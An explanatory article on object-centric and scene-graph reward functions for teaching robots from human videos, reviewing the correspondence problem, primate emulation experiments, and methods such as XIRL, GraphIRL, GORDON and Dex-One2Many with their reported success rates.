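# Object-centric and scene-change rewards for robots: defining a task by what happens to objects

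## What it means to define a task by its effect on objects

An object-centric reward specifies a task for a robot by scoring the positions, relations or motion of the objects around it, and largely ignores the robot's own movements. Researchers use such rewards mainly to teach robots from videos of people. A person's arm and a robot's arm have little in common, but when either moves a cup from the table to the shelf, the cup's position changes in the same way. A related type, the scene-change reward, compares the surroundings before and after the robot acts.

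One small task serves as the example throughout. A camera films a person pushing a wooden block 30 cm across a table to a painted mark. A robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper must then do the same with its own block.

### Rewards, policies and the scene abstraction

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state s of the world, takes an action a, and receives a number computed by the reward function r. The robot picks its actions using a policy, π(a | s). Training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ)], where γ is usually slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

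An engineer can write r by hand, or the robot can learn it from demonstrations. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, contrast this reward learning with imitation learning, in which the robot copies the action the demonstrator took in each state. Imitation needs no model of the demonstrator, but it reproduces the demonstrator's mistakes and works poorly when conditions change. A learned reward is meant to capture why the behaviour was good, so the robot can find its own way to earn that reward.

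Plain imitation is hardly possible with videos of people, because it needs the demonstrator's actions and a video contains only images, with no action labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, a survey of learning from body-worn cameras, add that human hands and robot grippers differ in shape and range of motion, that the cameras have different viewpoints, and that vision alone does not determine contact forces. The video of the block, for example, shows it sliding but not how hard the fingertips pressed. An agent's embodiment is its body's shape, its joints, its hand or gripper, and the ways it can move. The embodiment gap is the difference in appearance and movement between the demonstrator's body and the robot's.

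An object-centric reward gets round much of this gap by splitting the state in two, s = (agent, objects). For the gripper, the agent part holds the joint angles and the opening of the fingers, and the object part holds the positions of the block and the mark. A scene abstraction φ(s) is a reduced description of the full state, and the reward is a function of that description alone, written r(φ(s)). The simplest abstraction keeps the objects and drops the agent: φ(agent, objects) = objects. A reward for the block could then be

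r(φ(s)) = −‖p_block − p_mark‖,

the distance from block to mark with a minus sign. In metres it stands at −0.30 when the push begins, −0.15 halfway along and 0 on the mark. Nothing in the formula refers to an arm, so the same formula works on the film and on the robot, and two states with the block in the same place earn the same reward whatever the arm is doing. Other abstractions keep more of the scene, as in GraphIRL, which learns its reward from a graph of objects and their relations.

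The choice of φ largely decides whether the robot learns the right task. Bobu and colleagues require of a good representation that it hold everything relevant to the task and nothing irrelevant, and they put this as a score. With φ_R for the robot's representation and φ_H for the person's,

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ dim(Φ_R).

The sum runs over sequences of states, F is a linear map, and dim(Φ_R) is how many numbers the robot's representation contains. The squared error is large if no linear map can recover from φ_R what the person attends to, and λ is the penalty for each extra number. Adding the colour of the tablecloth to the block's φ increases the penalty by λ without reducing the error. Leaving out the block's rotation is harmless if the person only wanted the block on the mark, but it matters if they wanted it square to the table's edge. The formula alone does not determine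 which case applies, because φ_H is in the person's head.

Bobu and colleagues use a sweeping robot to illustrate the danger of a φ that captures too little. The robot's reward counts the dust it collects but has no term for dust put back on the floor, so the best policy is to dump the dust out and sweep it up again.

### Measuring the scene from video

A simulator stores the position of every object, so φ(s) can be read from it directly. With video, software has to estimate φ(s), and the methods in this field use a few tools to do so. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object in an image. A segmentation mask marks the exact pixels that belong to an object. A pose estimator gives the object pose, which is the object's position and orientation in space (six numbers for a rigid object). A point tracker follows chosen points on a surface from frame to frame. The path of one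 point is a point track, and the paths of many points on one object, combined with depth measurements, make up its 3D object flow.

These tools each yield a different φ for the same block. The centre of a detector's box gives the block's position in pixels, which someone must still convert to centimetres, and leaves out rotation. A pose estimator reports rotation, but a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn. Point tracks need no model of the block's shape, but a tracker can lose its points when the hand covers them, as it usually does during a push. Wang and colleagues name occlusion, ambiguous depth in single-camera footage and camera-tracking errors as causes of distortion and drift in reconstructed paths. These errors also affect any reward that depends on such a path.

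### The correspondence problem and effect metrics

Roboticists were asking what one body should copy from another long before anyone learned rewards from internet video. Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, begin with the easy case of two animals of the same species, age and sex, where one animal's left arm obviously corresponds to the other's left arm, and picking up a fruit corresponds to picking up a fruit. No such mapping is obvious between a person and a gripper. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001), in *Like Me?*, treated the search for a mapping, even a partial one, as a fundamental problem of imitation.

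*Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, states the correspondence problem in full. A demonstrator passes from a starting state through a series of sub-goals, which may consist of states, actions or effects. The imitator, whose body may be very different, must find its own actions that lead from a corresponding start through corresponding sub-goals.

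The three kinds of sub-goal come apart in the block task:

- **Actions.** The robot copies the person's motions: the shoulder swings, the elbow straightens, the wrist stays stiff. A gripper with other joints either cannot do this or ends up with its fingers somewhere else.
- **States.** The robot reproduces the sequence of arrangements that the person went through, including posture, with the arm bent behind the block at the start and stretched out at the end.
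- **Effects.** The robot gets the block to move as the person's block moved, by whatever means it has.

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, gave each of these a number. Their imitators were simulated jointed arms on a plane, each leaving a trail of paint. An action was a list of joint-angle changes of −10°, 0° or +10°, a state was the list of joint angles, and an effect was the stroke (x, y) that the arm's tip painted in one action. The effect metric is the distance between the demonstrator's stroke and the imitator's,

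μ_effect = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²),

and a perfect match scores zero. The experimenters then altered the imitator's arm segments while it was learning. Under the action metric, an arm with a shrinking middle segment still drew a smaller version of the pattern. The effect metric did very badly on shortened arms, which could not paint strokes as long as the demonstrator's. Some of the blame probably lies with the set-up, which paired single actions with single actions, so that a short arm could not make up one long stroke with two short ones. But the failure marks a limit on the whole idea, since an effect carries over only to a body that can produce it.

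Defining a task by its effect also requires choosing which effect to match. *Achieving Corresponding Effects* describes a system called Jabberwocky, which recorded the positions and orientations of three coloured blocks as a person arranged them on a 50 cm square surface, but nothing about the person's arms. The researchers defined several effect metrics, which disagree when the imitator's blocks start in different places from the person's. Suppose the person's block moves from 0 to a mark at 30 cm, and the robot's block starts at 10 cm. X is a block's starting position, X′ is its final position, M is the demonstrator (the "model") and I is the imitator.

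| Effect metric | What the imitator must achieve | Where the robot's block ends |
|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | X′_I = X_I + (X′_M − X_M) | 40 cm, which is 10 cm past the mark |
| Absolute displacement | X′_I = X′_M | 30 cm, on the mark |
| Relative position | The block forms a triangle with two other objects that has the same angles as the demonstrator's | Depends on where those two objects stand |

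The same distinction applies to rotation. The imitator can turn the block by the same angle as the demonstrator did, or turn it to face the same final direction.

Two simulated systems then repeated the arrangement of the blocks. One was an arm hanging over the table, and the other was three small wheeled robots, each representing one block. Both matched the demonstrated displacements, using a different metric for each block, although the wheeled robots had to ignore orientation because of the way they drive. The researchers tested no physical robots and chose the metrics in advance. They concluded that matching results is harder than the literature had acknowledged, even when actions and states are ignored.

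When the demonstrator and imitator start from the same layout and move the objects in the same order, the displacement metrics agree. A single film of an object being pushed 30 cm to a mark therefore fits "move it 30 cm" and "move it to the mark" equally well. Films from several starting points can distinguish the two. Alissandrakis and colleagues suggest repeated demonstrations as one remedy, along with pointing and other signals from the person.

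### Emulation, imitation and ghost displays

Psychologists who compare children with apes had already made a similar distinction. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, divide what an observer can copy from a demonstration into actions, results and goals. Copying only the actions is mimicry, copying only the results is emulation, and imitative learning involves copying all three.

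Carpenter and Call review an experiment with a rake that shows the difference in behaviour. Some apes and children watched a person flip the rake onto its more efficient edge and pull in a reward, while others saw only the pull. Apes who had seen the flip performed it no more often than apes who had not, and both groups got the reward equally well. Two-year-old children copied whichever technique they had seen, even when it worked less well.

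However, children do not copy everything. In another of the reviewed studies, children aged three to six watched an adult touch two places on a table with her arms crossed. If there were dots in those places, the children touched the dots but often did not cross their arms as she had. Without dots, they usually crossed their arms too. Whether they treated the arm movement as part of the task depended on whether the scene offered another goal.

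Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, wrote this trade-off as a formula. Their simulated observer ranks actions by

Q_out = λ_B Q_B + λ_E Q_E + λ_I Q_I,

where the weights λ add up to 1. Q_B holds the observer's own preferences, such as saving energy, Q_E scores how well an action reproduces the final effect, and Q_I scores how well it fits the demonstrator's inferred intention. Take two actions, A and B, that both turn state X into state Y, and a demonstrator who uses A. Then Q_E gives both actions the value 1. If A worked only nine times in ten, Q_E would fall to 0.9 for A, so reliability is the only thing that can separate them. Q_I gives A the value 1 and B the value 0, on the reasoning that the demonstrator could have used B and did not.

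The reasoning behind Q_I resembles what infants seem to do. Lopes and colleagues model an experiment in which 14-month-olds saw an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants used their foreheads too, compared with 21% when she was holding a blanket around herself. The panel lit up in both cases, so an abstraction that kept the panel and dropped the adult would omit the difference that changed how the infants responded.

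Chimpanzees can sometimes reproduce an effect without seeing an action they could copy. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, gave chimpanzees an upright tube with a peanut at the bottom, out of reach. The chimpanzees could get it by carrying water in their mouths and spitting it into the tube until the peanut floated up. None of them had solved the problem before. Thirteen watched another chimpanzee do it, and fourteen watched a person pour water into the tube from a bottle, which showed them the effect but no action they could copy. Five of the thirteen and three of the fourteen then succeeded. Both rates were significantly higher than without a demonstration, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With groups this small, however, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage from seeing the spitting. The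 three successes after the bottle demonstration are the stronger evidence that seeing the effect can be enough, because those animals had to come up with an action nobody had shown them.

A ghost display removes the demonstrator, so the objects seem to move by themselves. In *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, a study of nut-cracking, researchers hung a hammer on clear fishing line, raised it above an anvil and dropped it on a nut. Children can learn from such displays from about 17 months, according to *The Ghosts in the Computer*. Results for other primates are mixed. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* reports that macaques learned from a computer's choices. It also describes an experiment with a box whose door moved by itself, in which two-year-olds repeated the movement but great apes opened the door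 without matching it. Tennie and colleagues count three ghost studies with chimpanzees. In one, the animals learned nothing, even from a live demonstrator. In another, they learned only from the live demonstrator, and in the third they learned from both, but more from the live one. Tennie and colleagues suspect that the chimpanzees learned less from the ghost displays because these lacked company and any sign of a goal.

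If a reward leaves out the agent, every video is a ghost display, because the score would be the same if the person were invisible. The chimpanzee results suggest a drawback. Seeing water raise the peanut gave the animals a task specification, the part of the training signal that defines what counts as doing the task, but eleven of the fourteen still failed to find a way to do it. Seeing another animal spit could also have given them guidance, which helps in finding a solution without defining success. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* concludes from the ghost experiments that watching another individual act helps in the more elaborate tasks. A robot given only the block's final position must likewise search for a way to move it there.

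### Agent-agnostic and agent-dependent tasks

Baram and Mannor (2019), in *Inspiration Learning through Preferences*, applied the distinction to modern imitation learning. They call a task agent-agnostic if the agent's state is irrelevant to success, and agent-dependent if success depends on it. Lifting a box is agent-agnostic, since an arm on the ceiling can do it as well as an arm on a desk. Their example of an agent-dependent task is teaching a robot to dance. In the notation used above, a task is agent-agnostic when the true reward r*(agent, objects) does not depend on the agent argument.

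One proposal for agent-agnostic tasks is to copy the changes an expert causes in the environment and ignore the expert's policy. A classifier learns to tell the expert's state transitions from the learner's, and its score for the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ is the reward. Because the classifier's input doesn't include actions, the expert and learner can have different sets of actions. In one test, the expert controlled a simulated one-legged hopper with continuous commands, while the learner had only seven fixed actions. In three Atari games, learners restricted to primitive actions matched experts who had used longer, ready-made skills.

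These experiments support a narrower claim than the box-lifting example suggests. The expert and learner hoppers had the same body and differed only in their available commands, and none of the tests involved moving objects with a different body. Baram and Mannor also require the expert's and learner's states to come from the same source, because the classifier might otherwise learn to tell them apart by appearance. Comparing film of a human hand with film of a gripper would violate this requirement unless φ removed the hand first.

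A footnote in their paper implies that whether a task is agent-dependent or agent-agnostic depends partly on what one chooses to include in φ. Walking, which seems agent-dependent because no object has to move, becomes agent-agnostic once the state includes the walker's centre of mass. The reward can then score the walker's progress across the floor, using the walker's location as it would use the block's position. *Like Me?* similarly treats even dance as a sequence of effects that the imitator has to attain.

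Enlarging φ can make a reward harder to apply to different bodies, depending on the task. A person, a dog and a two-legged robot all have a centre of mass, so a reward for moving it forward still makes sense for any of them. A dance needs elbows, hips and a head, and a designer who adds those to φ must again decide which part of a one-armed gripper corresponds to a dancer's elbow.

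## Rewards learned from graphs of objects and their relations

An engineer can write the block task's reward in one line because the task has one moving object and one fixed goal. Laying a table or packing shoes into a box involves several objects, and success depends on how they are arranged, such as whether the cup is beside the plate or the shoe is inside the box. A scene graph represents this arrangement with a node for each object and an edge for the relation between each pair. The simplest graph-based reward uses a fixed formula to compare the graph of the robot's scene with the graph of a demonstration. Later methods train a neural network on many videos to estimate task progress from the graph.

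### Comparing two scenes edge by edge

In *Graph-Structured Visual Imitation*, Sieb, Xian and colleagues (2019) taught a Baxter robot to push, stack and pour, using a single video of a person as each demonstration. Their software turns every frame into a Visual Entity Graph, in which a node can be a whole object, a point on an object's surface, or a hand. The hand node is the person's wrist in the video and the centre of the gripper on the robot. Each node has a 3D position, and each node in the person's video has a counterpart in the robot's scene.

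Which edges are active depends on which object is moving. The software chooses a moving object as the anchor or, if nothing is moving yet, the object that will move next. It draws edges from the anchor to every other object, to the hand, and to points on the anchor's surface. For example, if a person slides a cup towards a plate with a jug behind it, the cup is the anchor, so its edges to the plate, the jug and the hand are active, but the edge between the plate and the jug is not.

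The cost at each time step is

C = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ ‖(xᵢ − xⱼ)_video − (xᵢ − xⱼ)_robot‖,

where the sum runs over pairs of nodes, x is a node's position, a is 1 if the edge is on and 0 if it is off, and w is a weight that the researchers set for each type of edge. The robot's reward is higher when this cost is lower.

Suppose the cup in the video is 10 cm to the right of the plate, and the robot's cup is 14 cm to the right of its plate. The two arrows from plate to cup differ by 4 cm, so with a weight of 1 this edge adds 4 cm to the cost. If the robot's cup were 10 cm to the left of its plate, the edge would add 20 cm, because the arrows would have the same length but point in opposite directions. Shifting the robot's cup and plate together across the table doesn't change this term, because it depends only on the difference between their positions.

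In the block task, this formula favours "move it to the mark" over "move it 30 cm", as long as the mark is a node. But it cannot determine which landmarks matter. The jug counts as much as the plate, and one video gives no evidence that the person was ignoring the jug. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this ambiguity with a method that tries to discover which spatial goal the reward should express.

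Sieb and colleagues' pushing experiment closely resembles the block task. The robot had to push a yellow octagonal block to within 1 cm of its target position beside a purple ring, from starting layouts that varied by up to 6 cm. It succeeded in all five runs, and in four out of five when the researchers swapped the octagon for a smaller orange square. Stacking worked in four runs out of five with the octagon and three out of five with the square, which is flatter and harder to grasp. Pouring also needed the point nodes, because the position of a can's centre doesn't show how far the can has tilted.

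The comparison method was a time-contrastive network, which compresses the whole image into 32 numbers and gives similar numbers to frames that are close together in time. It succeeded in one of ten pushing runs and none of ten stacking runs. When the octagon started in the gripper, it succeeded in three of five stacking runs. These samples are small, and the network learned from only about eleven videos per task. The results are good evidence that a graph can work with very little data, but weaker evidence that it would still outperform the network with much more data.

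### Learning a measure of progress

The formula above compares step t of the robot's attempt with frame t of the video, so it penalizes a robot that does everything right but slowly. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with temporal cycle consistency, which trains a network to match corresponding moments in videos of different speeds without labels. XIRL works on whole images and has become the standard baseline for graph-based rewards.

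Its central part is an encoder f, a neural network that turns each frame into a list of numbers called an embedding. Write z_A(t) for the embedding of frame t in video A. One training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a frame t in video A.
2. Find its "soft" nearest neighbour in video B. This is a weighted average of all B's embeddings, v = Σ αₖ z_B(k), with αₖ proportional to exp(−‖z_A(t) − z_B(k)‖²), so that similar frames dominate.
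3. Go back to video A. Give each frame k a probability βₖ proportional to exp(−‖v − z_A(k)‖²), and compute the expected frame number μ = Σ βₖ k.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce (μ − t)², the squared error of the round trip.

If one film of the block has 40 frames and a slower one has 100, a good encoder maps frame 20 of the short film, where the block is halfway, to about frame 50 of the long one and back to frame 20 with almost no error. An encoder that recorded only the colour of the tablecloth would give all 40 frames the same embedding, so every βₖ would be 1/40 and μ would be 20.5 whichever frame the trip started from. For a trip from frame 1, the loss would be 19.5², or about 380. To reduce the loss, the embedding has to change as the task advances, and in a similar way in both films.

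Once training is over, the reward is

r(s) = −(1/c) ‖f(φ(s)) − g‖²,

where φ(s) is the whole image in XIRL's case, g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos, and c is a scaling constant based on the average distance from first frame to goal. The reward rises towards zero as the scene comes to resemble a finished task. It needs no reference path, so a robot may take as long as it likes and use its own strategy. However, averaging the last frames makes sense only if the task is complete in all of them. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) identifies this assumption of successful demonstrations in XIRL and examines what happens when some of them fail.

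To test the reward, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a target zone. The agent has one of four bodies: a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep up all the debris at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move one piece at a time. The gripper's demonstrations last more than twice as long as the long stick's. They trained the encoder on three bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. XIRL did clearly better in this test than the other learned rewards they tried.

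### Replacing the image with boxes and distances

Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, found that XIRL's reward deteriorates when the videos look different from the place where the robot practises. Their method, GraphIRL, keeps the cycle-consistency training and the distance-to-goal reward but changes φ. A ready-made detector finds the hand and the objects in each frame, and each of them becomes a short vector,

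oᵢ = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, d₁, …, d_m),

which holds two opposite corners of its bounding box and the distances from its centre to the centres of the others. Colour, texture and background disappear at this step.

The encoder is an interaction network, a design that processes objects in pairs. It computes

hᵢ = A( S(oᵢ) + Σⱼ P(oᵢ, oⱼ) ),

where S, P and A are small neural networks. S processes one object by itself, P processes a pair, and A combines the results. The embedding of the frame is the average of all the hᵢ. With a hand, a block and a mark in the scene, the block's h therefore depends on its own box, on the block–hand pair and on the block–mark pair. No one specifies which of these distances should shrink during the task. The encoder has to pick that up from changes that recur across the videos.

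On X-MAGICAL, Kumar and colleagues again trained on three bodies and tested on the fourth, but this time they trained the encoder in the original environment and had the new body practise in one where the debris varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. The gripper succeeded 58% of the time with GraphIRL's reward and 35% with XIRL's, while the long stick succeeded 99% and 56% of the time. When they swapped the two environments, GraphIRL beat the image-based rewards on three of the four bodies. When training and practice took place in the same environment, GraphIRL and XIRL performed about equally well, even though the body was still new. GraphIRL's advantage on this benchmark therefore comes from using a reward that doesn't depend on the objects' appearance.

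The experiments with an xArm, a robot arm with seven joints, start from real videos of people doing three tasks. In Push, a cube has to reach a goal position. In Reach, the hand or gripper has to reach a disc. In Peg in Box, a peg tied to the gripper has to go into a box without hitting its sides. The researchers used 198 videos for Push, 256 for Reach and 162 for Peg in Box, with varied objects and goal markers. The arm learned in simulation, where the simulator's object positions supplied the bounding boxes for the reward. The finished policy takes camera images as input, so the real arm didn't need bounding boxes. The hand-written rewards in the comparison use the distance from the cube, peg or gripper to the goal.

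| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, simulated | 19% | 51% | 83% |
| Push, real arm | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Reach, simulated | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach, real arm | 4 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Peg in Box, real arm | 1 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

In simulation, GraphIRL came close to the hand-written reward on Peg in Box, while every image-based reward failed. On the real arm, the hand-written reward beat GraphIRL by only one trial out of fifteen on both Reach and Peg in Box, and GraphIRL led by only two trials on Push. The gap between GraphIRL and XIRL is much larger and appears in every row. On another simulated pushing task, with a randomly placed goal, the hand-written reward had a clearer lead, at 61% against 46% for GraphIRL and 13% for XIRL.

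One possible reason the learned reward beats the plain distance from cube to goal on Push is that the distance stays constant until the gripper touches the cube, so early in training it doesn't show which movements help. GraphIRL's graph includes the hand, so its reward could rise as the hand approaches the cube. Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation, and one of their plots counts against it, because the learned reward showed no progress in a failed episode where the cube made no progress towards the goal.

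In a test of the pairwise design, replacing the interaction network with an ordinary network that receives all the boxes as one long vector lowered success on simulated Push from 80% to 61%. With half of the videos, success was still 76%. With a quarter of them (49 videos), it averaged 67% but varied much more between training runs.

Besides rotation, boxes can miss other differences, such as whether a mug is full or empty. In *VIRL*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of graph abstractions in general, and they give each node visual features from the image as well as its geometry. This makes the reward somewhat sensitive to appearance again, but they report that it still generalises to scenes unlike the demonstrations and that their policy had the highest success rate in real-robot tests.

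### Splitting a long task into stages

A single distance to the goal becomes ambiguous when a task has several steps. For example, a scene with one shoe in the box and the other beside it may be close to the goal in the embedding, although the task is far from done. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) adapts the graph approach to multi-step tasks. Each node in its graph holds an object's class, such as "shoe", and its bounding box, and each edge holds a distance.

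Where GraphIRL averages all objects equally, GORDON weights them:

wᵢ = (1 + (α − 1)·activeᵢ)(1 − robotᵢ), with α = 2.

An object becomes active when its centre moves by more than 0.5% of its bounding box's diagonal over 40 frames, which is half a millimetre for a block with a 10 cm diagonal. It stays active for the rest of the episode, so a shoe still counts double after it has come to rest in the box. The robot has a weight of zero, so once the block has moved, the scene's average is (2h_block + h_mark)/3. GORDON also blanks the robot's features and deletes its edges before the network passes any information between nodes, because the gripper's position could otherwise affect the average through its neighbours.

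Training combines temporal cycle consistency with a reconstruction loss. Cycle consistency only requires the embedding to advance with the task, and many poor summaries of a scene meet that requirement. The reconstruction loss makes the embedding retain the layout as well, by penalizing the encoder when a second network, the decoder, cannot recover every object's class and bounding box from the embedding.

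The reward is the negative distance to the average goal embedding, plus a terminal bonus:

r = −‖z − z_goal‖ + 5·[p ≥ τ].

Here p is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the task is complete, and the bracket equals 1 when p reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The classifier's positive examples are the last 3% of frames in each demonstration.

GORDON finds the stages of a long task from the reward. During a demonstration, the reward tends to rise in steps, for example when the lid opens and when each shoe goes in. GORDON cuts the demonstrations where the slope of the reward changes sharply, then trains a separate encoder, reward and policy for each piece. During a full attempt, these policies run in order, and a motion planner moves the arm to the next starting position between them. In the three tasks that Protopapa and colleagues plot, the cuts fall close to where the simulator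 marks the end of each stage, although GORDON never used those marks.

Operators recorded the demonstrations by teleoperating robots in simulation, 100 times for a two-dimensional sorting task and 25 times for each of six three-dimensional tasks. The simulator supplied exact bounding boxes, classes and robot labels, so the results show how well the reward works with nearly perfect perception. They don't test the embodiment gap between a hand and a gripper, because the demonstrations showed robots rather than people. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

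| Task | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written, one reward | Hand-written, one per stage | GORDON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match objects to regions (2D) | 14% | 35% | 81% | – | 91% |
| Take umbrella out | 1% | 4% | 100% | – | 93% |
| Put rubbish in bin | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 99% |
| Put item in drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 95% |
| Put shoes in box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 82% |
| Take shoes out of box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41% | 56% |
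| Empty container | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 65% |

GORDON averages 74.4% success on the four long tasks, where GraphIRL never succeeds. GraphIRL's failures are only limited evidence against its graph, because a hand-written reward with full access to the simulator also scores zero on all four tasks when it has to cover the whole task at once. Splitting that reward by stage raises its average to 49%, and GraphIRL had no stages. Its policies opened the shoebox in 60% of attempts but never got a shoe inside.

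The short tasks make a fairer comparison because GORDON does not split them, and GraphIRL still succeeds in only 4% of attempts with the umbrella and none with the rubbish. Some of that difference may come from the terminal bonus, which GraphIRL lacks. On the shoebox task, with GORDON's distance reward but no bonus, 86% of attempts to open the box succeeded, but only 2.5% of attempts to place the first shoe did, and none to place the second. With the bonus, the success rates for the three stages were 99%, 99% and 95%. Protopapa and colleagues did not test GraphIRL with the bonus, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the graph.

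A bonus alone is not enough either. When the simulator's success signal was the only reward, the robot learned to open the box and usually to place the first shoe, but never the second. The distance term seems to bring the robot near the right arrangement, and the bonus then distinguishes a shoe that is in the box from one that is nearly in it.

### Whether the robot belongs in the graph

GORDON removes the robot from the graph, but an object-centric reward can also keep it. The 2019 graphs of Sieb and colleagues include nodes for the hand. The researchers normally gave the hand's edges a weight of 1, the same as edges between objects, but they raised it to 50 for a task in which the robot pushed a block along a path with a sharp 90° corner. At the corner, the robot had to stop pushing from one side of the block and move to another, and the block's path doesn't show how the hand changed sides.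 The researchers also report that imitating the hand critically improved reaching and grasping, since no object has moved yet while the hand is still approaching.

In these tasks the hand edges mostly provide guidance. In another pushing variant, the gripper had to stay closed, so the robot could not follow the person's hand exactly, but it still learned to move the block in a straight line. A robot that moved the block to its target differently would also have completed the task, although its cost would have been higher.

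In GraphIRL's Reach task, by contrast, the agent's position is part of the task. Kumar and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the end-effector, the working tip of the arm, stops within 5 cm of the goal, and no object has to move. Without the hand, the graph would contain only a stationary disc, so every frame of a video would have the same embedding and the reward would be constant. The end-effector therefore has to be a node, which brings back the correspondence problem, although a gripper is easy to match to a hand.

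Where objects do move, removing the robot can help or hurt. Protopapa and colleagues measured this on the shoebox task with a discrimination ratio, ρ = R⁺/R⁻, where R⁺ is the average total reward of successful attempts and R⁻ that of failed ones. The rewards are all negative, so a lower ratio means a clearer separation between successes and failures, and a ratio above 1 means that failures score better. For example, if successes total −60 on average and failures −100, ρ is 0.6. Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues made the same comparison for a previous version of the method in an earlier workshop paper, *Graph-Based Reward Learning and Automatic Subtask Discovery for Long-Horizon Manipulation*.

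| Reward | Robot in the graph | Robot removed |
|---|---|---|
| GraphIRL | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| GORDON | 0.760 | 0.629 |
| GraphIRL, workshop paper | 0.844 | 1.098 |
| GORDON's predecessor, workshop paper | 0.673 | 0.684 |

Removing the robot made GraphIRL's reward less discriminating and GORDON's more so. GraphIRL's reward probably got worse because cycle consistency needs something that changes with time. For much of a shoebox demonstration, only the arm is moving, on its way to the lid or to a shoe, so its position is a good indicator of time. Without the arm, GraphIRL receives long runs of identical graphs that no encoder could put in order. When a shoe does move, the plain average mixes it with all the stationary objects. GraphIRL's vectors also omit each object's class, so shoe and box differ only in geometry.

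GORDON's other components may make up for the robot's absence. Its activity weights double the influence of the shoe and, because they persist, record which objects have moved so far. The classes and the reconstruction loss preserve the layout. With this information, the arm's motion could be mostly a distraction, since an arm can move in much the same way whether an attempt fails or succeeds. Experiments support part of this explanation. With the robot removed, GORDON's ratio was 0.798 when trained on cycle consistency alone and 0.837 when trained on reconstruction alone, compared with 0.629 when trained on both. Protopapa and colleagues published no such test for the activity weights.

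The size of these differences calls for some caution. Adding random errors to the boxes changed GORDON's ratio from 0.629 to 0.583. The errors are unlikely to have caused this slight improvement, so a shift of about 0.05 probably means little. GraphIRL's loss of 0.083 is not much larger, but the workshop paper found a bigger loss in the same direction. GORDON's gain is larger and appears only in the newer version. The predecessor gave the robot zero weight in the final average, but its description mentions no deletion of edges beforehand, so information about the gripper may have leaked through neighbouring nodes. Other parts of the method also changed, which makes it impossible to attribute the improvement to this one step.

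Keeping the robot also made GORDON more sensitive to measurement errors. The same random errors raised the ratio of the version with the robot from 0.760 to 0.985, nearly the point where successes and failures score the same. Changing the scene's colours had no effect on any of the graph-based rewards, while XIRL's ratio rose from 0.898 to 1.759, so that failed attempts scored better than successful ones. However, the colour change could hardly have affected the graph-based rewards, because their boxes came from the simulator, whereas a real detector might miss a shoe in an unfamiliar colour.

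A better ratio does not always go with a better policy. On the sorting task in the workshop paper, removing the robot raised the success rate of policies trained with GraphIRL's reward from 0% to 34%, and of those trained with the predecessor's reward from 33% to 95%. On the shoebox task, removing the robot had worsened the ratio for GraphIRL and barely changed it for the predecessor. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks, but they suggest that whether to include the robot has to be tested on each task by training a policy.

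### Named relations and relations as hints

A method can also write the relations down instead of learning a distance. *Dex-One2Many* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input, to list which relations hold at each stage of a single human video. The relations come from a fixed vocabulary that includes "grasp", "contact" and "inside", along with "pre-grasp" and "pre-inside" for the approach to a relation. A new stage begins whenever the list changes. The hand is a node here too, since a grasp relates a hand to an object.

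Every relation in the vocabulary has its own reward. The reward for "pre-inside" depends on the distance between the object and the region that should receive it, and the reward for "grasp" depends on how firmly the contact forces hold the object. The task's reward gains a term each time a new relation enters the list, so the same relation rewards can be used for sweeping a toy into a dustpan and for using a hammer. The task's reward does not depend on the exact positions in the video or on the person's grip.

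The graph also supplies starting positions for practice. Software arranges the hand and objects to satisfy the relations of one stage, and the robot begins an episode there, so it can practise the end of the task before it has mastered the beginning. In simulated sweeping, the full method succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with about 16% without the intermediate starting positions and 0% without the relation rewards. The right relations can therefore specify a task, but the robot needs a good deal of help learning to satisfy them.

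On a real arm with a five-fingered hand, policies trained this way succeeded in 60–85% of trials when the objects started and finished in places the video had not shown. Two methods that follow the demonstrated motion succeeded in at most 15%. In simulation, Lee and colleagues used the same relations to train a separate policy for each of four combinations of arm and hand, and average success rates ranged from 94.6% to 96.8%. The policies learned different grips for different hands, which the "grasp" relation permits.

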